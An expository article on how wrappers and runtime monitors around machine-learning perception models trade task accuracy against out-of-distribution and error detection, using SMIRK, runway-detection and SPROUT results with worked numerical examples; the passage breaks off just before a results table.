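# Trade-offs Between Task Performance and Out-of-Distribution Detection in Wrapped Machine Learning Systems

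## Wrapped systems and how their two jobs are measured

A wrapped machine learning system consists of a primary model, which does a task such as finding pedestrians in camera images, and a wrapper, a separate component that can reject or override the model's output. Researchers have built such systems for cars, drones and ships because a neural network returns an answer for every input, even one unlike anything in its training data, and it can give a wrong answer with high confidence. Inputs unlike the training data are called out-of-distribution (OOD), and the rest are called in-distribution.

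The primary model and the wrapper have different jobs, and engineers measure them with different metrics. The primary model should be right as often as possible. The wrapper should stop the inputs or answers that the system cannot rely on and let the rest through. Improving performance at one job can reduce performance at the other. For example, a wrapper that rejected every image would let no wrong answer through, but would leave the car without a working pedestrian detector.

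### One image, step by step

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) describes SMIRK, an open-source emergency-braking system for pedestrians that a group of Swedish institutes and companies built and ran in a driving simulator. When its radar detects an object ahead, SMIRK calculates the time to collision, assuming that the car and the object keep their present motion. If that time is under four seconds, SMIRK sends the latest camera image to the primary model, a version of the object detector YOLOv5. The model draws a box around any region it classifies as a pedestrian and assigns the box a confidence value. SMIRK counts the box as a pedestrian if the value is at least 0.448. If the model finds no pedestrian, the process stops without running the wrapper.

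If the model does find one, the same image goes to the detector, the part of the wrapper that computes a score. SMIRK's detector is an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it from the compressed version. The team trained it on the primary model's training images, so it rebuilds images of that sort well and others badly. The score is the mean squared error between the original $x$ and the rebuilt copy $x'$, taken over all $n$ pixel values:

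$$s(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i - x'_i)^2$$

A score above 0.004 raises an alarm. The team chose that threshold so the number of rejected images roughly matched the number of outliers in its validation data. It also switched the detector off for objects less than 10 metres away, where the results were very unreliable. If an image passes the detector and also satisfies some simple rules, such as that pedestrians cannot be in mid-air, SMIRK brakes at full power.

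After an alarm, the system switches to its fallback. In SMIRK the fallback is not to brake, and the software keeps treating the object as an anomaly in every later frame. The team chose this because a driver can still brake for a pedestrian that SMIRK misses but can do nothing about a sudden full stop for a traffic cone. *Exploring the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI* (2021), an earlier paper on the same system, describes a different fallback, in which SMIRK would ask the driver to take over.

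*Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) found that systems relying on cameras mostly respond to an alarm by either handing control to a person or braking hard. Handing over is dangerous when the situation calls for a fast reaction, and braking hard may be dangerous on a motorway, so the usefulness of an alarm depends on the action that follows it.

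### Changed appearance, changed content

Inputs can be unfamiliar in two ways that matter for a wrapper. One is covariate shift, in which the appearance of the inputs changes but the right answers stay the same. Formally, the distribution of inputs, $p(x)$, changes while the distribution of labels given the input, $p(y|x)$, does not. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images that has to work at night. Rain, fog and a blurred lens have the same kind of effect.

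In a semantic shift the content changes, most simply because a new class of object turns up. Ferreira and colleagues describe a dog crossing the road in front of a model whose training classes include no dogs. Whatever the model answers will be wrong, since the right answer is not on its list. (They call this case novelty, and keep "semantic shift" for known classes in an unusual form, such as an overturned truck. The vocabulary in this field is not settled.)

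According to *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), a benchmark for OOD detectors, an ideal system keeps working when only the input's appearance changes and flags the input when its content changes. If the primary model still finds the pedestrian in the rain, an alarm throws away a good answer, whereas with the dog the alarm is the only help available.

Both kinds of shift differ from leaving the operational design domain (ODD), the specified conditions under which a system is meant to work. SMIRK's ODD is deliberately small, covering only single-lane country roads, clear daytime weather, speeds up to 70 km/h and at most one pedestrian. The ODD's boundary need not match that of the training distribution, which depends on the images the developers managed to collect.

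An image's appearance can place it inside the operational design domain (ODD) but outside the training distribution. This happens with a night image if a manufacturer declares that its system works at night but collects only daytime images. For SMIRK, the same image falls outside both. An image's content can also place it inside the ODD but outside the training distribution. Borg and colleagues list boxes, cones, pyramids, spheres and cylinders as objects that SMIRK may meet within its ODD, but only cylinders appeared in the training data, so a pyramid on the road is inside the ODD and OOD for the model. Hodge and colleagues use traffic signs as an example. For a car built for the European market, a Chinese sign lies outside the ODD, while a rare sign that occurs in only a few training images lies inside it, and the model may still have failed to learn it.

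The opposite mismatch is also possible. A car with SMIRK travelling at 90 km/h is outside the ODD, but its camera images may look just like the training images. An image-based detector would then miss the problem, and a check on the speedometer would work better.

### Filters and wrappers

Hodge and colleagues divide OOD detectors by where the algorithm sits. A filter, or built-in detector, is part of the model, which they write as $M_{OOD} \subset M$. It uses features of the primary model to decide whether an input is OOD. This is efficient because one algorithm does both jobs, but it tightly couples the detector's performance to that of the primary model.

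Hodge and colleagues use "wrapper" to mean a second algorithm around the first, $M_{OOD}(M)$. The wrapper makes an independent judgement, and developers can tailor it to the task, for instance to catch familiar inputs that the primary model gets wrong. But Hodge and colleagues note that wrappers are often specific to one model, and that a safety assessment has to consider trade-offs between the model's performance and the wrapper's.

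SMIRK's autoencoder is a wrapper by this definition. It reads the raw image and takes nothing from YOLOv5, so the team could use YOLOv5 without modifying it. However, Ferreira and colleagues point out that two networks trained on the same data do not necessarily learn the same features. An autoencoder that is independent of the primary model may therefore reconstruct an image well even when the primary model cannot handle it.

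The two types are less distinct than their definitions suggest. One of the simplest scores is the highest probability that a classifier assigns to any class, and the survey by Hodge and colleagues lists it under both filters and wrappers. Both placements make sense because the score comes from inside the primary model, while the threshold and the decision to reject can be in a separate component.

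### Measuring the two jobs

Task accuracy is the share of all inputs that the primary model answers correctly, whether or not the wrapper raises an alarm. The other measures depend on which inputs raise an alarm. In the definitions below, the detector is meant to flag OOD inputs, so a false alarm is an alarm on a familiar input.

- The true alarm rate, or detection rate, is the share of OOD inputs that raise an alarm.
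- The false alarm rate is the share of in-distribution inputs that raise an alarm.
- The acceptance rate is the share of all inputs on which the system uses the primary model's answer. Papers on selective classification, where a model may decline to answer, call it coverage.
- The error rate on accepted inputs is the share of those used answers that are wrong.

This example uses ten invented images to show how the numbers are calculated. The hypothetical primary model was trained on clear daytime pictures of adults on country roads. A higher score means a more unusual image.

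| Image | Familiar or OOD | Primary model's answer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult crossing the road | Familiar | Right | 0.10 |
| Empty road | Familiar | Right | 0.15 |
| Adult walking away | Familiar | Right | 0.20 |
| Adult half out of the frame | Familiar | Wrong (missed) | 0.25 |
| Traffic cone | OOD, content | Wrong (false pedestrian) | 0.30 |
| Adult far away | Familiar | Right | 0.35 |
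| Adult at dusk | OOD, appearance | Right | 0.45 |
| Adult in a long shadow | Familiar | Right | 0.55 |
| Adult in heavy rain | OOD, appearance | Wrong (missed) | 0.70 |
| Large dog | OOD, content | Wrong (false pedestrian) | 0.90 |

Six of the ten answers are right, so task accuracy is 60%. With a threshold of 0.40, the last four images raise an alarm. Three of them are OOD, out of four OOD images in all, and one is familiar, out of six. The system accepts the other six images, and two of those answers are wrong. A higher and a lower threshold give different results:

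| Alarm if score is above | True alarm rate | False alarm rate | Acceptance rate | Error rate on accepted inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 2/4 = 50% | 0/6 = 0% | 8/10 = 80% | 2/8 = 25% |
| 0.40 | 3/4 = 75% | 1/6 = 17% | 6/10 = 60% | 2/6 = 33% |
| 0.28 | 4/4 = 100% | 2/6 = 33% | 4/10 = 40% | 1/4 = 25% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.60 to 0.40 makes the detector better at finding OOD images but the system worse at the task. The system now also rejects two images that the primary model got right, the adult at dusk and the adult in a long shadow.

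Researchers use the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, to compare detectors without choosing a threshold. The curve plots the true alarm rate against the false alarm rate at every threshold. The area equals the probability that the detector scores a random OOD input as stranger than a random familiar one, with ties counting half. In the example there are 4 × 6 = 24 such pairs, and the OOD image has the higher score in 21 of them, so the AUROC is 0.875. Random guessing gives 0.5. The AUROC is the same whichever class a paper calls positive, as long as the paper reverses the direction of the score to match. It does not measure the false alarm rate at the threshold the system will actually use.

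Papers report the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate (FPR95), but its meaning depends on which inputs count as positives. If OOD inputs are the positives, the threshold is set to flag 95% of them, and FPR95 is the share of familiar inputs wrongly flagged as OOD. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents trained by reinforcement learning, uses this version. If familiar inputs are the positives, the threshold is set to accept 95% of them, and FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs wrongly accepted as familiar. *OpenOOD* (2022), *In or Out?* (2023) and *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) use this second version.

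The ten images give a different figure under each convention. With so few images, reaching 95% requires all of them. Flagging all four OOD images also flags two of the six familiar ones, or 33%. Accepting all six familiar images also accepts two of the four OOD ones, the cone and the adult at dusk, or 50%.

Becktor, Schöller and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects*, complain that papers cite one another's figures while switching between the two methods without saying so. To avoid this, they label their own results FPR95-OOD and FPR95-ID. The problem persists in *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a benchmark for medical images, which says that it treats OOD samples as the positive class and measures the false positive rate when 95% of the in-distribution data is correctly classified. Taken literally, this definition would give every detector a rate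 of 5%, so the figures presumably follow the other convention.

The first version is usually more natural for a safety requirement. Hodge and colleagues recommend that developers ask for a stated false positive rate at a stated true positive rate for OOD detection, instead of asking for "a robust OOD detector". The two rates specify what share of OOD inputs the wrapper must catch and what share of in-distribution inputs it may wrongly flag.

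### Where one job costs the other

A wrapper reduces task performance most directly by rejecting the primary model's correct answers. On SMIRK's independent test images, for pedestrians within 80 metres, adding the autoencoder cut false positives from 330 to 23 but raised missed pedestrians from 210 to 2,972. Nearly all of those misses were pedestrians that the primary model had detected and the wrapper then rejected. Borg and colleagues still found that the system met its requirements.

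Some of the loss occurs because the detector flags unfamiliar images rather than the model's errors. It will reject the image of the adult at dusk, whom the model found, and accept the image of the adult half out of the frame, whom the model missed.

Developers can try to improve the detector by changing the primary network so that its outputs or internal features separate familiar from unfamiliar inputs more clearly. This change may improve or worsen task performance. Ferreira and colleagues think that training a model to predict and reject at the same time can improve performance on a specific task, but any later change to the rejection part then requires retraining the whole model. Improving the primary model also affects the detector, because the remaining failures may differ in kind from those the detector used to catch.

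Finally, both parts need computing time and memory. SMIRK has to process at least ten images a second, and its designers limited the autoencoder's compressed representation to 1,024 variables to save graphics memory. Other detectors need far more. The ship classifier that Becktor and colleagues built runs the same network repeatedly on each image, with some neurons randomly switched off, and measures how much the outputs vary. They chose ten runs per image as the best compromise between detection and speed.

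## What false alarms cost the primary task

A wrapper that rejects correct answers makes a system less useful even though the primary model is unchanged. The number of correct answers it rejects depends partly on how rare OOD inputs are, which neither AUROC nor FPR95 reflects.

### A worked example

Suppose a system processes 100,000 inputs, of which 1% are OOD. The primary model is right on 95% of the familiar inputs and 40% of the OOD ones. The detector catches 95% of the OOD inputs and raises a false alarm, meaning here an alarm on a familiar input, on 5% of the familiar ones. Within each group, an alarm is equally likely whether the model's answer is right or wrong. These are the expected numbers, hence the halves:

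| | Inputs | Alarms | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 99,000 | 4,950 | 4,702.5 | 247.5 |
| OOD | 1,000 | 950 | 380 | 570 |
| All | 100,000 | 5,900 | 5,082.5 | 817.5 |

The wrapper flags 5% of the 99,000 familiar inputs (4,950) and 95% of the 1,000 unfamiliar ones (950), so about 84% of the alarms fall on familiar inputs. It removes about 15% of the model's 5,550 errors but also discards about 5,080 correct answers, or 6.2 for every error removed. The error rate on accepted inputs falls only from 5.55% to 5.03%.

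The detector is still much better than chance. Rejecting 5,900 inputs at random would remove about 330 errors, along with 17 right answers for each error. Since the model is right on 95% of familiar inputs, alarms on those inputs reject 19 right answers for every wrong one, while alarms on OOD inputs reject only two right answers for every three wrong ones. The overall ratio of right to wrong answers rejected depends on how many alarms fall on each kind of input.

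To calculate it for other cases, let $N$ be the number of inputs, $\pi$ the OOD share, $t$ the true alarm rate and $f$ the false alarm rate. Let $a_F$ and $a_O$ be the model's accuracy on familiar and OOD inputs. Then:

$$\text{right answers lost} = N\,[(1-\pi)\,f\,a_F + \pi\,t\,a_O]$$

$$\text{errors removed} = N\,[(1-\pi)\,f\,(1-a_F) + \pi\,t\,(1-a_O)]$$

Changing only the OOD share gives very different results for the same model and detector:

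| OOD share | Alarms on familiar inputs | Errors removed | Right answers lost | Right answers lost per error removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 98% | 6% | 4,783 | 15.6 |
| 1% | 84% | 15% | 5,083 | 6.2 |
| 10% | 32% | 56% | 8,075 | 1.4 |
| 50% | 5% | 88% | 21,375 | 0.7 |

If a team tests its detector on equal numbers of familiar and OOD inputs, one in twenty alarms would be false. But if only one in a thousand inputs is OOD in deployment, nearly all of the detector's alarms would be false.

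The threshold matters as well. The next table keeps the OOD share at 1% and uses invented pairs of alarm rates, of the kind a detector might produce at different thresholds:

| True alarm rate | False alarm rate | Errors removed | Right answers lost | Right answers lost per error removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 305 (5%) | 294 | 1.0 |
| 80% | 1% | 530 (10%) | 1,261 | 2.4 |
| 95% | 5% | 818 (15%) | 5,083 | 6.2 |
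| 99% | 20% | 1,584 (29%) | 19,206 | 12.1 |

Lowering the threshold loses more right answers per additional error removed than the averages in the last column indicate. Raising the true alarm rate from 80% to 95% removes another 288 errors but loses 3,822 more right answers, about 13 for each error removed. That is worthwhile only if one error does more harm than 13 needless rejections. Even a perfect detector would remove only 600 of the 5,550 errors, because the model makes most of its mistakes on familiar inputs.

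### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

Counting answers ignores the fact that some errors and some rejections do more harm than others. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues, 2022) proposed three measures that let developers use the actual consequences. "Monitor" is the paper's word for the component that raises the alarm.

Their method gives each prediction two scores. The safety return, $R^S$, adds up how safe the system's situation is from that prediction to the end of the run. The mission return, $R^M$, does the same for progress with the task. Write $f$ for the primary model, $(f,m)$ for the model with its monitor, $f^*$ for an imaginary model that is always right, and $p(x)$ for the probability of meeting input $x$ within the ODD, $\mathcal{D}$. The measures are:

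$$\text{Safety gain} = \int_{\mathcal{D}} p(x)\,\big(R^S_{(f,m)}(x) - R^S_f(x)\big)\,dx$$

$$\text{Residual hazard} = \int_{\mathcal{D}} p(x)\,\big(R^S_{f^*}(x) - R^S_{(f,m)}(x)\big)\,dx$$

$$\text{Availability cost} = \int_{\mathcal{D}} p(x)\,\big(R^M_f(x) - R^M_{(f,m)}(x)\big)\,dx$$

Safety gain is the part of the unmonitored model's hazard that the monitor removes, and residual hazard is the part that remains. Availability cost is the useful work lost because of the monitor. Nobody can calculate the integrals that define these quantities for a real road, so developers average over a labelled test set instead.

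The simplest scoring gives a safety return of 0 when the system accepts a wrong answer and a mission return of 0 when it rejects a right one. Each return is 1 otherwise. Each measure is then a share of all inputs. In the worked example, the safety gain is 0.008, the residual hazard is 0.047 and the availability cost is 0.051. Under this scoring, a false alarm is an alarm on a right answer, whether or not the input is familiar, and the rest of this section uses the term that way.

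An application by Guerin and colleagues in the driving simulator CARLA shows how much this simple scoring can leave out. A car travels along a city street until a pedestrian steps out from between parked cars. A YOLOv5 model detects pedestrians, and the car brakes if one appears in a danger zone ahead. The monitor checks each image for low contrast, which can indicate fog or a faulty camera, and for detection boxes that appear suddenly between frames. If it finds either, the car stops. The team ran 53 simulations of 220 frames each, with disturbances such as smoke, sun flare and missing pixels.

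Without the monitor, 15% of the runs ended in a collision. The monitor prevented half of those collisions, but it cut availability, measured by the number of frames in which the car was moving, by 80%. The monitor looked better when the same runs were scored frame by frame, with a safety gain of 0.187, a residual hazard of 0.060 and an availability cost of only 0.065.

The results differ so much because one alarm stops the car for the rest of the run. If each frame had an independent 6.5% chance of a false alarm, the first would come after about 15 of 220 frames on average. In practice, alarms cluster because fog affects many frames in a row, but the calculation shows how a low false-alarm rate per frame can stop the car on a large share of journeys. The safety result is less certain than the availability result because it is based on only about eight accidents (15% of 53 runs).

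### Three monitors on a runway detector

A study of aircraft landing gives a fuller set of measurements. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, trained a small YOLOv5 model to find the runway in images taken during an approach, and then added three monitors:

- The ODD monitor checks the aircraft's position and attitude against a permitted landing cone. For example, the aircraft has to be within three nautical miles of the runway and rolled by no more than ten degrees.
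- The OOD monitor measures the image's brightness, saturation, entropy and number of edges. It raises an alarm if any of the four lies in the extreme range of the training images.
- The out-of-model-scope (OMS) monitor looks for signs that the model itself is failing. It reads values from the last layer before the output and raises an alarm if they lie outside the ranges recorded for correct detections in training. It is a built-in detector in the sense used earlier.

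The monitors run in series, and an alarm from any of them rejects the image. The test set has 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that the model had not seen. An image counts as an error if the model misses the runway, places its box too inaccurately or reports a runway that is not there. Without monitors, the model fails on about one image in five, a residual hazard of 0.202.

To compare the gains with the costs, it is necessary to know what each figure is a share of. Dario and colleagues describe the availability cost in words as a proportion of safe situations, but their formula divides by all images. Their results agree with the formula. On some badly corrupted images a monitor rejects everything, and there the safety gain and the availability cost add up to exactly 1. If the cost were a share of the correct answers alone, it would be 1 by itself. Both figures are therefore shares of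 all images, and dividing the cost by the gain gives the correct answers lost per error caught, shown in the last column:

| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Correct answers lost per error caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.202 | 0 | |
| ODD | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 3.5 |
| OOD | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 3.7 |
| OMS | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 1.7 |
| ODD + OOD | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.275 | 3.7 |
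| ODD + OMS | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.203 | 2.7 |
| OOD + OMS | 0.071 | 0.131 | 0.202 | 2.8 |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 3.2 |

Together, the three monitors catch about half of the errors, but the system loses 39% of the answers that the model got right, an availability cost of about 0.3.

The ODD and OOD monitors do only slightly better than rejecting images at random, which would lose about 4.0 correct answers per error caught because the model is right on 79.8% of the images. Adding the OOD monitor to the other two is no better than randomly rejecting images that those two let through. The model gets 4.7 of those images right for every one it gets wrong, and the OOD monitor also loses 4.7 correct answers per extra error caught.

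These numbers may not generalise. The OOD monitor is deliberately simple, chosen to illustrate the principle. It is also debatable whether an answer given outside the landing cone should count as useful, since the system is not supposed to work there even if the model happens to find the runway. Still, Dario and colleagues conclude that the availability they measured is too low for a safety-critical system.

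The ranking changes when the images are corrupted. Dario and colleagues applied brightness changes, two kinds of blur, fog and Gaussian noise, each at three levels. The aircraft's recorded position stays the same, so the ODD monitor cannot detect any of this. Some of the results for the other two are below, with the safety gain first and the availability cost second:

| Images | Errors without a monitor | OOD monitor | OMS monitor |
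|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.202 | 0.041 / 0.150 | 0.040 / 0.066 |
| Medium frosted blur | 0.386 | 0.060 / 0.134 | 0.062 / 0.108 |
| Heavy fog | 0.293 | 0.281 / 0.666 | 0.080 / 0.090 |
| Heavy noise | 0.816 | 0.816 / 0.184 | 0.047 / 0.085 |

On clean images the OMS monitor is clearly better because it catches as many errors with less than half the loss to the primary task. In heavy noise it catches only 0.047 of a possible 0.816, less than rejecting the same number of images at random would catch. Dario and colleagues explain that the same disturbances affect both the model and a monitor tied to it. Another likely reason is that noise makes the model miss the runway entirely, leaving the monitor no detected box to check.

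In heavy noise, the OOD monitor catches every error, but only because it rejects every image. In fog, it rejects 95% of the images, although the model still gets 71% of them right. The OMS monitor rejects fewer correct predictions in fog for each error it catches, but it misses most of the errors.

Dario and colleagues consider a high rejection rate acceptable for corrupted images because they are rare. That is reasonable for those images, but their rarity also means that most of the lost correct answers come from clean images. Suppose 100 out of 10,000 images have heavy noise. The OOD monitor would reject all 100, catching 82 errors and losing 18 correct answers. On the other 9,900 images, it would catch about 406 errors and lose about 1,485 correct answers.

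### Any alarm, or agreement

Combining monitors so that any alarm rejects the input is attractive because each monitor can cover a different threat. The false alarms accumulate, however. If the monitors raise false alarms independently at rates $f_1, \dots, f_n$, the combined rate is

$$1 - (1-f_1)(1-f_2)\cdots(1-f_n)$$

If a system raises an alarm whenever any of its monitors does, three monitors that each have a 5% false alarm rate produce a combined rate of about 14%, and ten produce about 40%, assuming their errors are independent. The combined rate is lower if the monitors tend to raise false alarms on the same inputs, but it can never be lower than the highest individual rate.

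The runway monitors come close to the independent case. Of the images the model gets right, the ODD monitor rejects 20%, the OOD monitor 19% and the OMS monitor 8%. The formula gives a combined rate of 40%, and the measured rate is 39%. The OOD monitor is itself such a combination, since any of its four image properties can trigger an alarm.

An obvious remedy is to reject an input only if several monitors agree. Suppose three independent monitors each flag 80% of the dangerous inputs and 5% of the harmless ones:

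| Rule for rejecting | Dangerous inputs rejected | Harmless inputs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Any alarm | 99% | 14% |
| At least two alarms | 90% | 0.7% |
| Three alarms | 51% | 0.01% |

Requiring two alarms looks excellent here only because all three monitors can detect the same threats. Monitors that cover different threats rarely raise alarms on the same input. For example, the ODD monitor will never raise an alarm for a noisy image taken from a permitted position.

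The published runway results are enough to calculate the effect of requiring monitors to agree on the clean images. The overlap between two monitors is the sum of their separate safety gains minus their combined gain, and the same formula applies to availability costs. Requiring at least two alarms would have given a safety gain of about 0.025 at an availability cost of about 0.058. The OMS monitor alone does better, with a safety gain of 0.040 at an availability cost of 0.066. Requiring all three alarms would have reduced the availability cost to about 0.006, but the safety gain would have been only about 0.005, which means catching one error in forty.

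Some systems instead require agreement to accept an answer. *Fail-Controlled Classifiers*, by Khokhar, Zoppi and colleagues, describes a "k-out-of-n" rule in which $n$ classifiers process the same input and the system uses an answer only if at least $k$ of them give it. Raising $k$ increases the number of rejections. Requiring more agreement can therefore cause more false alarms if the components must agree to accept an answer, or fewer if they must agree to reject one.

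### A trained rule for rejecting

SPROUT, a wrapper developed at the University of Florence, replaces the fixed rule with a trained one. It treats the primary model as a black box and calculates several measures of uncertainty for each prediction (Khokhar, Zoppi and colleagues, 2026, *Design, framework and benchmark of safety monitors for black-box classifiers*). These include how evenly the model spreads its probabilities over the classes, whether other classifiers agree, and how well an autoencoder can rebuild the input. A further classifier, the adjudicator, uses all the measures to decide whether to reject the prediction.

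For classifiers of tabular data, the team trained the adjudicator on more than 13 million predictions, each labelled right or wrong, from nine types of classifier on 26 datasets. They then tested it on unseen datasets. Because the labels record only whether a prediction was right, the adjudicator learns to recognise errors whatever their cause. Measures of unfamiliarity had little influence on it. The autoencoder's score accounted for under 2% of the feature importance in the tabular version and about 9% in the image version.

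In the best result, SPROUT rejected every wrong prediction and almost no correct ones. A logistic regression model was wrong on 22.63% of SDN20, a network-intrusion dataset, and SPROUT rejected 22.64% of its predictions. The rejection rate is high only because the model is poor. On Food-101, a set of food photographs, SPROUT reduced the errors of the image classifier AlexNet from 16.69% to 3.28% of all predictions.

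Other results are much weaker. On photographs of flowers and on the facial-expression dataset FER2013, SPROUT removed only a small share of the errors. With the neural network TabNet on UNSW, another network-intrusion dataset, the rejection rate matched the model's error rate, yet many errors remained. When those two rates are equal, the system rejects one right answer for every error it lets through.

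An earlier paper on SPROUT, *Ensembling Uncertainty Measures to Improve Safety of Black-Box Classifiers* (Zoppi, Ceccarelli and Bondavalli, 2023), reports that wrapping a decision tree on the same dataset halved the errors but reduced the share of inputs that received a correct answer from 85.2% to 80.2%. About 60% of the rejected predictions were errors, so the system lost roughly 0.7 correct answers for each error removed.

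That is far better than the 3.2 of the combined runway monitors, but the tasks, data and error rates all differ. Even with the same wrapper, the share of rejected predictions that are errors can vary widely between datasets. In one experiment from *Fail-Controlled Classifiers*, a second tree-based classifier checked the inputs to a decision tree. On network-intrusion data, 44% of the rejected predictions were errors, compared with 99.5% on data from an industrial control system. A developer therefore cannot assume that a rejection figure from a published benchmark will hold for a new system.

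SPROUT also slows classification, which Khokhar and colleagues found took about four times as long for supervised models of tabular data and about five times as long for images. Most of the delay comes from running the additional classifiers, whose agreement is the most informative measure. A developer who needs faster predictions could leave them out, but would probably catch fewer errors.

### After the false alarm

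All of these figures count a false alarm as one lost answer. What it really costs depends on the fallback.

If the fallback is to hand the input to a person, that person can still supply the right answer, but each alarm takes their time and attention. Someone checking images at a desk for ten seconds each would need about 16 hours to get through the 5,900 alarms in the worked example, and would spend most of that time on answers that were already right.

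The same rates would be unacceptable in a moving car. A system that checks ten images a second processes 100,000 images in under three hours, so the driver would receive an alarm every 1.7 seconds on average. The alarms would probably come in bursts because consecutive images are similar, but the false alarm rate would still need to be far below 5%. Limiting false alarms to one an hour would require a rate of about 0.003% if each frame counts separately.

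Emergency braking needs no human reaction, but it isn't possible for aircraft in flight, and in a car a false alarm interrupts the whole journey. The simulated car lost 80% of its availability this way. A sudden stop can also cause a rear-end collision, so a model of braking risk has to count false alarms as a separate hazard.

Guerin and colleagues also tested a drone looking for an emergency landing site. If the monitor rejects every candidate site, the drone opens a parachute wherever it is, so rejecting a safe site can put people in danger. In some cases the safety gain was negative.

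With a second model as the fallback, a false alarm may add only computing time. *Fail-Controlled Classifiers* calls this arrangement "recovery blocks". The system runs alternative classifiers one after another until one gives an answer that passes its own check, and it rejects the input if none does. The paper recommends putting fast classifiers first, along with those that let few errors through even if they reject many inputs, because later classifiers can still answer those inputs.

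The second model also needs a way to reject inputs. Suppose that in the worked example it answers all 5,900 alarms and is right on 97% of the familiar inputs and 60% of the OOD ones. The system now gives 94,739 right answers, slightly more than the 94,450 of the primary model alone, so the loss of availability is gone. But the second model also makes about 530 errors, so the system makes only 5% fewer errors than the primary model alone, instead of 15% fewer.

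The average delay can also be misleading. If the primary model takes 20 milliseconds and the second model takes 90, an alarm rate of 5.9% raises the average to only about 25 milliseconds. But each image that raises an alarm still takes 110 milliseconds, which is too long if the system must finish each image before the next arrives 100 milliseconds later.

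## Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers are different targets

A false alarm can mean an alarm on a familiar input or an alarm on a correct answer. Which definition is used affects which detector looks best, because a detector that is excellent at finding unfamiliar inputs may be poor at finding wrong answers.

### Four combinations

An input is either familiar or OOD, and the primary model's answer is either right or wrong. The ten invented pedestrian images used earlier include all four combinations:

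| Input | Model's answer | Example | Ideal OOD detector | Ideal error detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Right | Adult crossing the road by day | Accepts | Accepts |
| Familiar | Wrong | Adult half out of the frame, missed | Accepts | Rejects |
| OOD | Right | Adult at dusk, found | Rejects | Accepts |
| OOD | Wrong | Large dog, labelled a pedestrian | Rejects | Rejects |

Over the ten images, an ideal OOD detector would catch three of the model's four errors and reject one right answer.

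Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, gave the error detector's target a name. They call the set of inputs that a model $f$ answers correctly its scope:

$$\mathcal{D}_f = \{x : f(x) = \Omega(x)\}$$

A model's scope is the set of inputs for which it gives the correct answer, $\Omega(x)$. Any other input is out of model scope (OMS). Retraining the model changes its scope, whereas whether an input is out-of-distribution (OOD) depends only on the task and the training data. Guérin and colleagues regard OOD detection as a stand-in for OMS detection, which assumes that a network has learned whatever its training data contains.

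They also point out that nobody can say exactly where OOD begins. When they brightened the test images of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, a moderate change lowered the model's accuracy by about 13% but left more than 80% of its answers correct. Researchers could reasonably call those images either familiar or OOD. It is much easier to check whether an answer is right, provided the test images have labels.

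If a monitor flags a familiar image that the classifier got wrong, the alarm is a false positive for OOD detection but a true positive for avoiding failures. In *Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning*, Ferreira, Guiochet and colleagues (2021) therefore scored every alarm against both targets. They tested three monitors on 79 datasets and found them no more accurate than a random monitor.

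### What a perfect OOD detector would miss

To find out how much the choice of target matters, Guérin and colleagues used three image datasets as familiar data: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (similar photographs in 100 classes) and SVHN (house numbers). They paired each with nine OOD sets:

- three sets of images from new classes;
- three copies of the test images with altered brightness, added blur or enlarged pixels;
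- three sets of adversarial images, which an attacker has altered slightly to make the model fail.

With two network designs, DenseNet and ResNet, this gave 54 test cases.

In their first experiment, they knew which images were OOD, so they simulated a perfect detector that rejects all of those images and nothing else, and counted how many of the model's errors it caught. On the new-class sets, every rejection was justified because the model had no right answer available, but the median share of errors caught was still below 93%. The detector missed more errors on the altered and adversarial images, where it also rejected many correct answers.

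The 7% understates the problem for a system that rarely receives OOD inputs, because most of its errors are on familiar inputs. If the model misclassifies 7% of familiar inputs and every input from a new class, a perfect OOD detector catches 93% of the errors when half the inputs are from new classes, but only 13% when 1% are.

The second experiment compared six real monitors, four that used the classifier's outputs and two that used values from the layer before. Guérin and colleagues used the same monitors and images in both settings and changed only the definition of a correct alarm. They compared each pair of monitors over the 54 cases with a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which checks whether one consistently does better than the other.

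The monitors ranked differently at catching errors than at catching OOD images. Outside-the-Box, which rejects an image if the model's internal values fall outside the ranges seen in training, clearly caught the largest share of errors but did not stand out at catching OOD images. A developer who wanted to catch as many errors as possible but consulted only the OOD results could have picked another monitor.

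Outside-the-Box also improved when the team stopped treating the model's training errors as examples of safe inputs. One of their networks misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images. These were often outliers that stretched the monitor's ranges. Excluding misclassified images raised the average share of errors caught from 75% to 77%, while the share of alarms that fell on errors stayed at about 68%. The gain is small, but the change adds no runtime overhead.

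For the other five monitors, the team used the threshold with the best F1 score, which balances missed errors against needless alarms. Finding it requires labelled examples of what the monitor should reject, which a developer may not have. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a study of how to choose such thresholds, adopted the OMS definition because it avoids ambiguity about what counts as OOD.

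### Better at unfamiliarity, worse at errors

A method can improve OOD detection but worsen error detection. *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether six methods that help detect OOD images also separate a classifier's right answers from its wrong ones on familiar images. The baseline was the highest probability the classifier assigns to any class. AUROC here is the probability that a random right answer gets a higher confidence score than a random wrong one. Logits are the class scores before the network converts them into probabilities. These are the results for one network, ResNet110.

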